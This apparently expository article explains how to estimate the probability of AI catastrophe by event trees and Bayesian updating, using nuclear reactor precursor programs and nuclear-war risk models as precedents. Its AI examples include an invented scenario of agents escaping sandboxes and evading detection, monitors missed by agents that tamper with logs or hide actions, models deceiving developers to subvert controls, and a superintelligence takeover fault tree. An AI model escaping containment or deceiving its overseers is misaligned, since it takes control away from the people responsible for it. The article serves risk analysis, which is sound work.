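# Estimating the probability of AI catastrophe from near misses, red-team tests and exercises

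## What has to be estimated, and what the three kinds of record observe

An AI catastrophe is a large-scale disaster that an AI system causes, or that people cause with an AI system's help. Governments and AI developers want to know how probable one is because the answer affects how much precaution is justified. People usually estimate the probability of a harmful event by counting past cases. An insurer, for example, can estimate the chance of a house fire by dividing the number of fires in past years by the number of houses. This method doesn't work for AI catastrophe because none has happened yet, and a count of zero over a few years is compatible with a very wide range of probabilities.

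Reactor engineers faced the same difficulty with rare meltdowns, and researchers on nuclear war still face it. Both groups turned to other evidence, chiefly near misses and simulated crises. AI researchers have these too, along with many tests in which people deliberately try to make a system fail. Each kind of evidence bears on only some parts of the estimate, so analysts must divide the estimate into steps before they can use the evidence.

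### The threshold

A probability needs a defined event. California's Senate Bill 53 (2025), a law on developers of the most computation-heavy AI models, offers a concrete one. It calls a risk catastrophic if such a model could play a material part in a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or that causes over $1 billion in property losses. Serious injuries count alongside deaths, so an incident could cross the line without killing anyone. The incident must also take one of three forms:

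- the model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- the model, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

The figure of 50 is a legislative choice. A California Assembly committee's analysis of an earlier draft gives the figure as "more than 100 people".

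Other definitions are looser or much stricter. Perset and Aranda (2024), in the OECD paper *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, call an event an AI disaster if it disrupts the functioning of a community or society and may test or exceed its capacity to cope. They set no numerical threshold. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, gives several million deaths as an example of catastrophe and treats threats to humanity's long-term potential as a subset of catastrophes.

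A threshold of several million casualties is tens of thousands of times higher than a threshold of 50. Two analysts who agree on every fact about AI can still report very different probabilities of catastrophe because they use different thresholds. If every event above the higher threshold also crosses the lower one, the probability of crossing the higher threshold cannot be larger. How much smaller it is depends on the chance that a disaster with 50 casualties grows into one with millions, which has to be estimated separately.

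### The event tree

A pathway is a sequence of events that leads from a first failure or attack to a catastrophe. An event tree is a diagram of pathways. It starts from an initiating event and branches at each barrier, meaning anything that can stop the sequence, such as a monitor or a human reviewer. The barrier holds on one branch and fails on the other. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the method to the Reactor Safety Study that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. In a reactor, the initiating event might be a loss of coolant, and the branches show whether each safety system and operator action works.

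For a single pathway the arithmetic is a multiplication:

**catastrophes per year = initiating events per year × P(step 1) × P(step 2) × … × P(last step)**

Each P is a conditional probability, the chance that a step occurs given that all earlier steps have occurred. For example, a monitor may catch 99 in 100 ordinary errors but far fewer actions by an agent that has already tampered with the logs. Only the lower catch rate applies to steps that follow the tampering. The usual reason the two rates differ is a common cause, a single condition that makes several barriers fail together.

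When there are several separate pathways, the analyst adds their frequencies to get the expected number of events per year. If events occur independently at a steady yearly rate λ, the probability of at least one in t years is 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt when λt is small.

The numbers in this example are invented. AI agents, which use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks, work inside sandboxes, which are closed-off computing environments. Agents escape their sandboxes 10 times a year. A fifth of these escapes are not detected in time, and one in ten of those undetected escapes gives the agent lasting access to outside systems. An agent with lasting access then has an unknown probability p of causing a catastrophe, by the California threshold.

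| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps | Expected events per year |
|---|---|---|
| Agent leaves its sandbox | initiating event | 10 |
| Nobody detects it in time | 0.2 | 2 |
| It gains lasting access | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| It causes a catastrophe | p | 0.2p |

If p is one in a million, the result is one catastrophe in five million years. If p is one in ten, it is one in fifty years, or about an 18% chance within a decade. These rates differ by a factor of 100,000, although the first three rows of the table are the same in both cases.

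Better counts of the early steps would not close that gap. If the analyst had each of the first three numbers wrong by a factor of three, all in the same direction, the result would be off by a factor of 27, while the range of p spans a factor of 100,000. Waiting would not help much either. Lasting access occurs once in five years, so even a p of one in a thousand would produce a catastrophe only once in 5,000 years on average. After fifty years without a catastrophe, the analyst still could not distinguish that p from one in a million. The last row is an unobserved step, which means that it has never occurred in the record and nobody can estimate its probability by counting.

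The tree may also be incomplete. Jackson and colleagues point out that the classical method assumes analysts can specify the ways of failing in advance. They consider this a poor fit for language models, which work in open-ended environments, can fail in ways that hide the error, and reach their outputs by a logic that outsiders cannot read. A missing pathway adds nothing to the total, so an incomplete tree gives too low a figure even when every number in it is right. Some pathways are hard to draw at all. A gradual loss of human control over decades, for example, may have no identifiable first event. Chin distinguishes linear pathways from those with feedback loops and cascades, and recommends traditional risk techniques only for the linear ones.

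### An early pathway model for AI

Barrett and Baum (2017) applied these methods to AI in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, well before the current generation of agents. In their scenario, humans build a "seed AI" that can improve its own hardware or software. By repeatedly improving itself, it becomes a superintelligence, significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects. It then gains enough advantage to dominate the world and uses it to cause a global catastrophe.

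Their diagram is a fault tree, which starts with the disaster and works backwards to the conditions that could produce it. The conditions are joined by AND gates, which require all of them to hold, or OR gates, which require only one. Near the top of the tree are six conditions that must all hold. Superintelligence through self-improvement must be possible, somebody must create the seed AI, and containment must fail. Human attempts to make the AI's goals safe must also fail, the AI must not make its own goals safe, and nothing must deter it from acting unsafely.

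An analyst with a conditional probability for each of the six could multiply them. Barrett and Baum supplied none because they considered many of the parameters highly uncertain, and in a plain-language summary they left the probabilities to future research. Tests of present systems bear to some extent on containment and on attempts to make goals safe, though none of those systems is a superintelligence. No record bears on deterring a superintelligence.

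The structure of the tree was uncertain too. Barrett and Baum listed four types of safety measure that designers might build in before self-improvement begins. They could not settle whether any one of them would be enough or all four were needed, so they labelled the gate "AND/OR?". Suppose, for illustration, that each measure fails with probability 0.5, independently of the others. If one working measure is enough, safety fails only when all four fail, which has a probability of about 0.06. If all four must work, the probability that safety fails is about 0.94. Disagreement about how the steps connect can therefore matter as much as disagreement about their probabilities.

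### Near misses, red-team tests and exercises

A near miss is an event in which part of a pathway occurred but the rest was prevented or did not follow. In the invented example, near misses get to different points along the pathway. Each year, somebody catches eight escapes in time, and about two more go undetected but lead to no lasting access. Occasionally, the agent gains lasting access but no catastrophe follows.

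The OECD uses different categories. Perset and Aranda define an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to actual harm: injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violation of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) kept both definitions. Near misses count as hazards, not as a separate category. The OECD's experts had at first placed them at their own level between hazards and incidents, but dropped it because they found it hard to determine objectively when a hazard had come close to causing harm.

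An event tree partly gets around that problem by expressing closeness to catastrophe as the product of the probabilities of the remaining steps. In the invented example, the probability of catastrophe is 0.02p when an agent has just left its sandbox and p when it has lasting access. Nuclear engineers use the word "precursor" only for an event that an analyst has placed on a defined pathway and scored this way.

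Whether an event counts as a near miss also depends on the end point. An agent that breaks into a company's servers and destroys data has caused an incident in the OECD's sense, but the same event is a near miss if the end point is the threshold in California's Senate Bill 53 of 50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage. The breaches by AI agents in 2026 should be classified in both ways. Three of the four kinds of "critical safety incident" listed in the bill require that death, injury or other harm has already happened. The fourth is a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

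Near misses are valuable because they happen in real conditions, with real users and defenders. They are evidence mainly about the early steps of a pathway. Escapes that nobody discovers are missing from the count, so a record of escapes tends to understate how often detection fails. Press-based collections are also biased, because the mix of incidents follows journalists' interests and may not match how common each kind is in the world. Hoffmann (2025) gives this caution about the AI Incident Database, which holds both harms and near misses. She used it in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* to reconstruct the "chain of harm" between an AI system's deployment and the damage.

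The other weakness is that a yearly count of events is a poor guide to the following year unless the exposure is also known. Exposure is the number of opportunities for an event to occur, in units such as reactor-years, agent runs or queries. Ten escapes amount to a rate of one in a thousand if there were ten thousand runs, but one in a million if there were ten million. If the rate per run stays fixed and the number of runs grows tenfold, escapes per year also grow tenfold.

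In a red-team test, people or automated systems try to make an AI system fail or to cause harm with it. The testers choose which step to test and know the exposure exactly, because they count their own attempts. Such a test can estimate the conditional probability of a single step under attack, for example the share of attempts in which a monitor misses an agent that is hiding its actions, but not how often such attempts occur in the world. The testers also create the earlier steps artificially, so their estimate fits the tree only to the extent that the set-up resembles the conditions in which a real sequence would reach that step.

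An exercise, such as a war game, tabletop exercise or drill, is a simulated crisis in which people, and sometimes AI models, play out decisions. An exercise fails when the participants do not stop the simulated pathway, perhaps because they notice too late or because nobody has the authority to shut a system down. Exercises provide evidence about human decisions, which the other two kinds of record rarely capture in the late stages of a crisis. They provide no evidence about how often the initiating event occurs, because the organisers write it into the script. Exercises are also usually run only a few times, and the participants know that no one will be hurt.

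In the invented example, near misses can inform the first three rows, and red-team tests can inform the second and third. Exercises can inform p a little, because p depends partly on how people would respond to an agent with lasting access. Splitting p into smaller steps helps only if somebody can observe at least one of those steps.

### How data change a probability

Every conditional probability in the tree is uncertain, and a standard way to express that uncertainty is a Beta distribution. This is a curve over the values from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two positive numbers, a and b. Its height at a probability q is proportional to q^(a−1) × (1−q)^(b−1), and its mean is a/(a+b). Roughly, a and b are the numbers of imaginary cases in which the step did and did not occur.

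If the step occurs s times in n real trials, the probability of that result for a given q is proportional to q^s × (1−q)^(n−s). (Statisticians call each occurrence a success, even when it is a monitor's failure.) Bayes' rule multiplies the two expressions, so the exponents add and the new curve is again a Beta distribution, with a + s in place of a and b + n − s in place of b. Its mean is (a+s)/(a+b+n).

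In an example for the detection step, again with invented data, an analyst with no prior opinion starts from Beta(1, 1), which is a flat line. If 4 of 20 escapes went undetected at the time, the result is Beta(5, 17), with a mean of 0.23 and a standard deviation of 0.09. If 40 of 200 went undetected, the mean is 0.20 and the standard deviation is 0.03, and the choice of starting curve hardly matters.

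According to Jackson and colleagues, one of the main attractions of Bayesian models for AI risk is that analysts can revise an estimate in this way as results arrive from capability benchmarks, red-team exercises and observed incidents. But the simple rule above only works if every trial has the same q. A new model version may have a different q, and so may a system under deliberate attack. If an analyst pools ordinary runs with red-team attempts, the resulting average describes neither.

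Suppose three agents have gained lasting access and none has caused a catastrophe. The analyst who began with a flat distribution now has Beta(1, 4) and puts p at 0.2. A colleague who began at one in a thousand, with a weight of ten imaginary cases (Beta(0.01, 9.99)), now puts it at about 0.0008. Both applied the rule correctly to the same three events, but their estimates imply one catastrophe in 25 years and one in 6,500 years, respectively. With so little data, nearly all of the difference comes from what each believed before the first agent escaped.

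## Accident precursors in nuclear power and other industries

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses near misses to estimate how often reactor cores suffer severe damage, through its Accident Sequence Precursor program. Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, describes the program as the pioneer of this kind of work. In 1978 a review group asked the NRC to analyse real operating events with the methods of the Reactor Safety Study. The agency set up the program in the summer of 1979, a few months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. The program is still running, and the NRC published the *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2025 Annual Report* in June 2026.

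The program's end point is inadequate cooling of the core, which is partway to a public disaster. Large amounts of radioactive material escape only if the containment systems also fail. *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents* (Cottrell, Minarick and colleagues, 1984) used the phrase "potential severe core damage" for any sequence in which the cooling and shutdown systems fell below a set minimum, although the fuel might survive it.

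### From an event report to a conditional probability

The work starts with reports that federal law requires plant operators to file whenever a plant departs from the terms of its licence or a safety function fails or degrades. NRC inspectors work permanently at every plant and would readily notice a missing report, and the penalties for not reporting are severe. Sattison calls compliance "virtually absolute". That was less true of the earliest data, because the formal reporting system began only in mid-1975 and analysts had to use comparable older reports for earlier years.

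Analysts then screen the reports. The program's first study, *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents* (Minarick and Kukielka, 1982), searched about 19,400 reports from 1969 to 1979, selected 529 for detailed review and kept 169 as precursors. It kept an event if a function needed to control an accident had failed, more than one such function had degraded, or an unusual initiating event had occurred, such as a total loss of off-site power. The reviewers relied heavily on their judgement. William Cottrell, who directed the centre that did the work, wrote in the preface that not every specialist would agree with every choice.

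Next, the analyst places each event on an event tree. The early program had standard trees for four initiating events: loss of the main water supply that carries heat away from the reactor, loss of off-site power, a small coolant leak and a break in a steam line. Each of the two US reactor types, pressurized-water and boiling-water, had its own set. An event that fitted none of these trees needed its own. In the 1980–1981 data, about 47% of the estimate for pressurized-water reactors came from sequences that did not fit the standard trees well.

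The last step is to calculate the conditional core damage probability, which is the chance that the event would have ended in core damage given what had gone wrong. The analyst treats equipment that failed as failed and gives everything else its usual probability of failing. The calculation differs for initiating events and equipment failures, as figures from Cottrell and colleagues illustrate. They estimated that an average boiling-water reactor lost off-site power 0.019 times a year, and that its emergency power had a 0.0022 probability of failing when needed.

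- If a plant loses off-site power and its emergency power works, the chance that it would have lost both is 0.0022.
- If emergency power is out of service for 30 days while the outside supply holds, the expected number of off-site losses in that time is 0.019 × 30/365, or about 0.0016. This is also roughly the chance of losing both.

In either case, the analyst then multiplies by the probabilities of the remaining steps, including the chance that the operators do not recover the situation in time.

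The second calculation depends on how long an outage lasts. *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) lists two failures of the same type of high-pressure emergency cooling system. At Hatch 2 in Georgia, a false signal shut the system off for about four hours. At Browns Ferry 2 in Alabama, the system had a failed component for 92 days. The analysts classed only the Browns Ferry failure as a precursor. A fault of this kind currently counts as a precursor if it raises the probability of core damage by at least one in a million.

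To estimate the frequency of core damage, the early analysts added up the conditional probabilities and related the total to the exposure:

**core damage frequency ≈ sum of the conditional probabilities ÷ reactor-years of operation**

For example, if ten precursors occur in 100 reactor-years, and each has a one in a thousand conditional probability of leading to core damage, the estimated rate is one core damage event per 10,000 reactor-years.

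### The first estimates and the fall after Three Mile Island

The first two studies gave very different results.

| | 1969–1979 | 1980–1981 |
|---|---|---|
| Event reports searched | about 19,400 | about 8,400 |
| Chosen for detailed review | 529 | over 390 |
| Precursors | 169 | 58 |
| Estimated severe core damage events per reactor-year | 2.3 × 10⁻³ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ |

The estimates correspond to one event in about 430 reactor-years and one in about 6,250. Minarick and Kukielka originally published a range of 1.7 × 10⁻³ to 4.5 × 10⁻³ for the 1970s, but Cottrell and colleagues later used 2.3 × 10⁻³ so that the estimates for both periods would have the same basis.

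About half of the original estimate came from one event, the accident at Three Mile Island. A single accident was too little evidence to show how often to expect one under the conditions of early 1979, and Cottrell asked in the 1982 preface whether anyone could say if the rate was once every 4 years or once every 100.

The estimate fell by 93% between the two periods, but the program's analysts did not say how much of the fall came from repairs after Three Mile Island. Cottrell and colleagues pointed to somewhat more reliable systems, additional ways of protecting the core, and fewer coupled failures. The number of precursors per reactor-year had hardly changed, but the later ones were less dangerous.

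In a memo from the NRC's licensing staff, *Board Notification (BN-82-75)*, Novak (1982) wrote that about 85% of the risk in the first study "should be mitigated" by changes the NRC had required after events at four plants, including Three Mile Island. This was an expectation, written two years before the second study appeared. Removing 85% from 2.3 × 10⁻³ would leave about 3.5 × 10⁻⁴, roughly twice the later estimate. Operators were still introducing the changes in 1980 and 1981.

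Some of the fall could have occurred without any repairs. If accidents like Three Mile Island are rare and random, most two-year periods will not contain one. If that accident accounted for half of one period's estimate, the next period's estimate would drop by about half even if no plant had changed. Cottrell and colleagues cautiously treated the fall as only a sign of a downward trend.

Minogue (1983), in *Interim Research Information Letter 136 Accident Sequence Precursor Program*, reported that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, considered the first estimate thirty times too high. The institute's engineering objections included that the standard trees did not adequately represent the equipment at actual plants and that the analysts gave operators too little credit for improvising. But the institute had also extended the reactor-years into 1982 without adding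 the precursors from the extra years, which automatically lowers the estimate, and had assumed that repairs made after past accidents would work as expected.

Minogue, who directed the NRC's research office, considered the estimated frequency of core damage the program's least reliable result, because later steps in an event tree depend more on extrapolation and less on observation. Even some of the earlier steps had little data behind them. Minarick and Kukielka used just eight events to estimate the failure probability of the auxiliary feedwater system, an important backup. Minogue had more confidence in the list of the 52 most significant precursors, which he thought was a reasonably defensible guide to the most important problems.

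Sattison warns against reading a trend across the program's later reports, because its methods kept changing. The analysts moved from two sets of trees to trees for classes of plant, and from 1994 to much more detailed models. They also changed which events counted. In 1987 they found 63 precursors, as many as in 1985, but included only 33 in the main body of their report, because from that year an event needed a conditional probability above one in a million. The apparent improvement from 63 to 33 came entirely from the new rule. In 1990 they reported 28 precursors and another 53 potentially significant events that were impractical to analyse.

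Even a steadier method would have few events to work with. Hunter counts 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, the fewest in any ten-year period of the program's history, and finds no significant trend in their total risk during that decade. Two of the 74 account for about 65% of the risk, so one more or one fewer event of that size would change the total risk far more than a dozen ordinary ones.

### Why the sum overcounts

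Adding up conditional probabilities can count the same accident more than once. Suppose an accident happens only if an initiating event A occurs while a backup system B is down. A occurs 0.1 times a year, and B is down 1% of the time. If A and B are independent, the true accident rate is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 a year.

An analyst who scores both kinds of precursor gets a different answer:

- Each A event has a conditional probability of 0.01, the chance that B would have been down. With 0.1 such events a year, they contribute 0.001.
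- B is down for a total of 0.01 years in each year. The expected number of A events in that time is 0.1 × 0.01, so the outages also contribute 0.001.

The sum is 0.002, twice the true rate, because the analyst has counted the same possible accident once through its initiating event and once through the failed backup. The overcount grows if the analyst also counts completed accidents, each with a probability of 1. In a long record these would add another 0.001 a year, for a total of about 0.003.

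In *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018) object to the score of 1 that the NRC's analysts gave Three Mile Island. A relief valve stuck open there but might have closed, so the same circumstances would not always lead to core damage.

The analyst can avoid the overcount in the example by scoring only the A events or only the B outages, either of which gives 0.001. But this leaves half the data unused, which is a serious loss when events are rare. Alternatively, the analyst can use the whole record to estimate the frequency of A and the downtime of B separately, then multiply them. This assumes that A and B are independent, so the product is too low if the storm that causes A also tends to knock out B. A score for an actual event can reflect this kind of common cause, because the analyst sees both failures in the same report.

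Alternatives to the plain sum include the Cooke–Goossens, Bier and Abramson estimators. *Core damage frequency estimation using accident sequence precursor data* (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 1998) compared all three with the plain sum on precursors from 1990 to 1993. The comparison could measure how much the estimates differed, but not which was closest to the true frequency of core damage in those years. Because nobody knows that frequency, any claim about the estimators' bias had to rest on theory.

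A simulation avoids that difficulty because the researcher sets the true accident rate and can measure each estimator's error against it. *The performance of precursor-based estimators for rare event frequencies* (Bier and Yi, 1995) took this approach to help analysts choose an estimator. But a simulation cannot test whether the event trees for real reactors are right. The overcount in the example is a factor of two or three, whereas the industry and the NRC's contractors disagreed by a factor of thirty, largely because they differed over which events to include and how much credit to give to repairs and operators.

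### How precursor estimates compare with actual core damage

Wheatley and colleagues compared precursor estimates with actual accidents. They count five commercial power reactors whose cores were damaged in major accidents: one at Three Mile Island in 1979, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011. Over about 15,000 reactor-years of operation worldwide, that is a rate of 3.3 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, with a 95% confidence interval from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³. They acknowledge disagreement over whether to count Fukushima as three accidents and whether to count Chernobyl at all.

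They also made separate precursor estimates for four groups of countries. The table below uses those estimates, excluding the three accidents and related events at Fukushima. Multiplying each estimate by the reactor-years gives the number of damaged cores expected from the remaining precursors.

| Region | Reactor-years | Estimate per reactor-year | Expected damaged cores | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
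| United States | 4,300 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 | 1 |
| Northern and western Europe, Canada | 5,500 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.6 | 0 |
| Japan, Korea, India | 2,800 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.4 | 3 |
| Eastern Europe, including the former Soviet Union | 2,300 | 4.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 | 1 |
| Total | 14,900 | | 3.2 | 5 |

The totals are surprisingly close for such a rough method. But the precursors and the accidents come from the same years, so their agreement is a check on consistency, not a successful forecast. The conditional probabilities for precursors outside the United States are also very imprecise, because Wheatley and colleagues converted them from severity ratings on the International Nuclear Event Scale.

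The largest gap is in the Japanese group, where a single tsunami led to core damage in three reactors. With an expected value of 0.4, the chance of at least one accident is about a third, so one accident would be unsurprising. But an estimate that adds up separate events does not account for three accidents at once from a common cause. The same earthquake and tsunami also struck the neighbouring Fukushima Daini plant, which flooded, but one of its four external power lines survived and the operators kept control of the reactors.

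For American plants since 1980, the precursor estimate is much lower, at about 0.6 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year. There were no core damage accidents in those 3,440 reactor-years, but this is only weak evidence for the estimate, which implies just 0.2 accidents in that time. Even if the true rate were 8.7 × 10⁻⁴, more than fourteen times as high, there would be a 5% chance of seeing none.

### Fixed accident ratios

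A much simpler method is to assume a fixed number of near misses for every accident. The best-known ratio comes from Herbert Heinrich, an American insurance engineer, who wrote in 1931 that for every major injury at work there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents without injury. Other rules of thumb put the ratio at 50 to 100 near misses per accident. People have also applied such ratios to risks very different from workplace accidents, including nuclear war.

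Sattison's conditional probabilities for the nuclear precursors of 1984 to 1986 range from below one in a billion to above one in a hundred. An analyst who skips the event tree and divides the number of near misses by a fixed ratio, such as 100 or 300, is therefore making a poor assumption, that every near miss has the same conditional probability.

The ratio of precursors to accidents can also change within a few years in a single industry. Precursors occurred at about the same rate per reactor-year in 1980–1981 as in the 1970s, but the estimated frequency of core damage fell by a factor of 14. The estimated number of precursors per accident therefore rose by about the same factor.

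The ratio of precursors to accidents also differs between countries. Wheatley and colleagues' database has 82 precursor events for Japan, Korea and India, where three cores were damaged, or about 27 events per damaged core. It has 54 for eastern Europe, where one core was damaged, and 327 since 1980 for the United States, where no cores were damaged in that period. At one accident for every 50 to 100 near misses, the American plants would be expected to have had between three and seven accidents. Even with three expected, the chance of having none is only about 4–5%.

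The ratios probably differ partly because the databases don't count the same things. American records may contain more minor events because American reporting is more thorough. Events in the two lowest severity classes number 245 in the United States and only 12 in eastern Europe. This further undermines the use of fixed ratios, because a ratio means little unless everyone who uses it defines near misses the same way and finds the same share of them. The 1987 rule change, for example, nearly halved the number of reported precursors without making any reactor safer.

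Ratios also fail across levels of severity because minor and major accidents often have different causes. A chemical plant that repairs its slippery floors may halve its near misses and minor injuries without changing the chance of an explosion. An analyst who divided the new count by 300 would conclude that explosions had become half as likely.

### Conditions for a valid precursor analysis

Many other industries collect reports of near misses. *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (Phimister, Bier and Kunreuther, 2004) describes programs in aviation, the chemical industry, health care and nuclear power. Aviation has long had a confidential reporting system. The European Union requires member states to report near misses at sites that hold large quantities of dangerous chemicals.

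Most of these systems exist mainly to find and fix hazards. Gnoni and Saleh (2017), in *Near-miss management systems and observability-in-depth*, found no established standard for designing them and no agreed definition of a near miss. They argue that the ultimate aim should be to improve safety, and that a system that only analyses data falls short. A single report can improve safety if it leads a company to replace a faulty valve. Investigators of the *Challenger* and *Columbia* space shuttle disasters found that warnings had recurred before each loss without anyone recognising their implications. Estimating a frequency from the same reports is more demanding. To use AI incidents as precursors in this way, an analyst would need some equivalent of the conditions that made such estimates possible for reactors.

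American power reactors come in two basic types, and engineers know which systems must work after each kind of failure. They can therefore identify which barriers remained after an event, and can pool data from similar plants. Sattison notes that a model of a single plant is based on too few events, while a model of the average plant hides important differences between plants. By 1994, after fifteen years of work, the program had 75 plant-specific models for more than 100 reactors.

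**The estimate requires near-complete reporting.** An unreported event is missing from the sum, so the estimate is too low by that event's conditional probability. Legal duties to report and resident inspectors largely solved this problem for reactors. Sattison adds that a program must address people's reasons for not reporting, such as fear of repercussions and the wish to protect proprietary information. It must also keep its reporting rules stable, or changes in the rules will look like changes in safety.

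Airlines rely less on people's willingness to report incidents because they also routinely check flight recorders for moments when an aircraft exceeded its normal limits. Gnoni and Saleh think that the nuclear, chemical and oil industries could use this approach more.

The NRC knows how many reactors operated and for how long. It also needs to know how often backup systems had to work, and operators rarely need them outside tests. The early analysts estimated how many times each safety function had to respond in scheduled tests and real events, then divided the observed failures by that total to estimate the probability of failure. Without the tests, they would have had a list of failures but little idea of how often the equipment worked.

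Even in an industry that meets all these conditions, risk models have gaps. About 30% of the American precursors of some significance between 2000 and 2010 involved sequences of events that the NRC's models did not include, according to Wheatley and colleagues. Analysts learned of these sequences because something had gone wrong at a plant and the operator had to report it.

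## Crises and false alarms as evidence on nuclear war

No country has used nuclear weapons in war since August 1945, when only the United States had them, so no nuclear-armed state has ever attacked another with them. Researchers estimating the probability of such an attack can study decades of crises and false alarms, but none of these ended in nuclear war. This makes nuclear war the closest precedent for estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe.

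Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018) searched seven decades of literature for *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* and found only a handful of studies that model or quantify that probability. Three of these, by Hellman, by Barrett and colleagues, and by Lundgren, use the record of crises and false alarms in different ways.

### From a crisis to a war

Martin Hellman, a Stanford engineer, published *Risk Analysis of Nuclear Deterrence* in 2008. He analysed a single pathway, in which a crisis over Cuba leads to a full-scale nuclear war. He explained the calculation in a later course handout, *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis* (2012). It has four steps:

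- **An event occurs that could start a crisis over Cuba.** Hellman counted three in 50 years, or 6% a year. They were the American missiles in Turkey from 1961, President Reagan's threat in the 1980s to blockade Cuba again, and the American plan for missile defences in eastern Europe.
- **The event leads to a crisis.** Only the missiles in Turkey did, so he used one in three.
- **Somebody uses a nuclear weapon in the crisis.** He used 10% to 50%, based on what participants in the 1962 crisis said about the danger.
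- **The war becomes full-scale.** His overall result implies 10% to 50% here too.

The first two steps give one crisis like the Cuban missile crisis every 50 years, or 2% a year. Multiplying by the probabilities for the other two steps gives a risk of 0.02% to 0.5% a year. Hellman compared this risk with that of living among 200 to 5,000 nuclear power plants, and called the estimate a lower bound because it covers only one way for deterrence to fail.

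The number of initiating events cancels out when the first two steps are multiplied, so they are not separate pieces of evidence. If Hellman had counted six events instead of three, he would have multiplied 12% by one in six and again got 2%. The only historical information in the estimate is therefore that one Cuban crisis occurred in 50 years. A count of one gives a 95% confidence interval from one crisis in about 2,000 years to one in nine years. Hellman acknowledged that 1% or 4% a year would also be arguable.

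Hellman based his estimate of the chance of nuclear use on officials' recollections of the Cuban missile crisis, which differed enormously. President Kennedy put the odds of war "between one out of three and even". His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put them at about one in 100, and another adviser, Douglas Dillon, saw no real risk of a nuclear exchange. Hellman discounted Bundy and Dillon because American officials had not known that Soviet submarines near Cuba carried nuclear torpedoes, and had given little thought to the possibility that Soviet troops on the island had battlefield nuclear weapons. Using Bundy's figure as the low end would have reduced the bottom of Hellman's final range from 0.02% to 0.002% a year.

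Hellman later preferred a cruder method, and in *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA* (2020) he considered only powers of ten. He rejected 10% a year as too high because the chance of getting through 60 years without a nuclear war would have been less than one in 500. He rejected 0.1% as too low because it would mean that current policies could continue for about 1,000 years before a war. That left about 1%, which he took to mean 0.3% to 3%. The lower limit depends on his judgement that the world could not get through 1,000 years of crises, since the 60 years without a nuclear war support only the upper limit.

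### Modelling false alarms

*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) used false alarms to estimate how often American or Russian leaders would launch missiles because they mistakenly believed they were already under attack. The estimate excluded deliberate first strikes and unauthorised launches. Barrett and Baum later applied the same kind of model, a fault tree, to superintelligence.

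American officers handle a possible attack in stages. A signal from one type of sensor leads to a Missile Display Conference, at which operators investigate. If a second type of sensor confirms the signal, they hold a Threat Assessment Conference. If that produces high confidence in an attack, they call a Missile Attack Conference and brief the president, who decides whether to launch. The number of known cases falls sharply at each stage:

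| Stage | American cases | Roughly equivalent Soviet or Russian case |
|---|---|---|
| Missile Display Conference | 43 to 255 a year, 1977–1983 | no public count |
| Threat Assessment Conference | two a year in three of those years, none in the other four | 1983 satellite alarm |
| Missile Attack Conference | none known | 1995 Norwegian rocket |
| Launch | none | none |

Barrett and colleagues assumed that an alarm needs confirmation from a second type of sensor in calm periods, but that in a crisis even an unconfirmed signal could reach the leaders if operators failed to explain it in time. If operators take y minutes on average to explain an alarm, and leaders have w minutes to decide, the chance that the alarm is still unexplained at the deadline is e^(−w/y) in their model.

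Missile Display Conferences averaged 143 a year between 1977 and 1983, so a 20-day crisis would contain about eight. Suppose, for illustration, that operators need two minutes on average to explain an alarm. If leaders have ten minutes to decide, there is about a 5% chance that at least one alarm during the crisis will still be unexplained when their time runs out. If they have only two minutes, about three alarms will be. Submarines close to an enemy's coast can cut the time leaders have to decide almost to zero. In the model, moving both countries' submarines farther away reduced the median yearly probability of war by two-thirds.

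The decision to launch is a step with no known occurrences. Barrett and colleagues knew of only one occasion when a leader considered an immediate response to a warning of attack. In 1995 Russian radar operators detected a scientific rocket from Norway, and President Yeltsin did not launch. For steps that have never been observed, the model starts with a flat distribution and updates it on the past cases. One case without a launch gives a Beta(1, 2) distribution for the probability of launch, with a mean of one in three and a 90% range from about 3% to 78%.

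If analysts using the same method assume fewer false alarms, leaders have fewer occasions to mistake one for an attack, which lowers the estimated risk of war. But the record then also contains fewer alarms that officers correctly dismissed, so the estimated chance of dismissing the next one falls. This offsets part of the reduction in estimated risk.

In their preprint, Barrett and colleagues gave a mean of 2% a year and a median of 0.9%, with a 90% range from 0.02% to 7%. If leaders would never believe an alarm outside a crisis, the mean falls to 1% and the median to 0.3%, and the range runs from 0.001% to 5%, a factor of 5,000. The crisis rate in both versions came partly from Hellman, and the alarm counts were thirty years old because the American military had stopped releasing them in the mid-1980s.

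They checked the result against the 37 years from 1975 to 2012, in which no such war occurred. That record rules out a constant rate above about 8% a year at the 95% confidence level, but it cannot distinguish 2% from 0.02%.

### Rereading the Cold War

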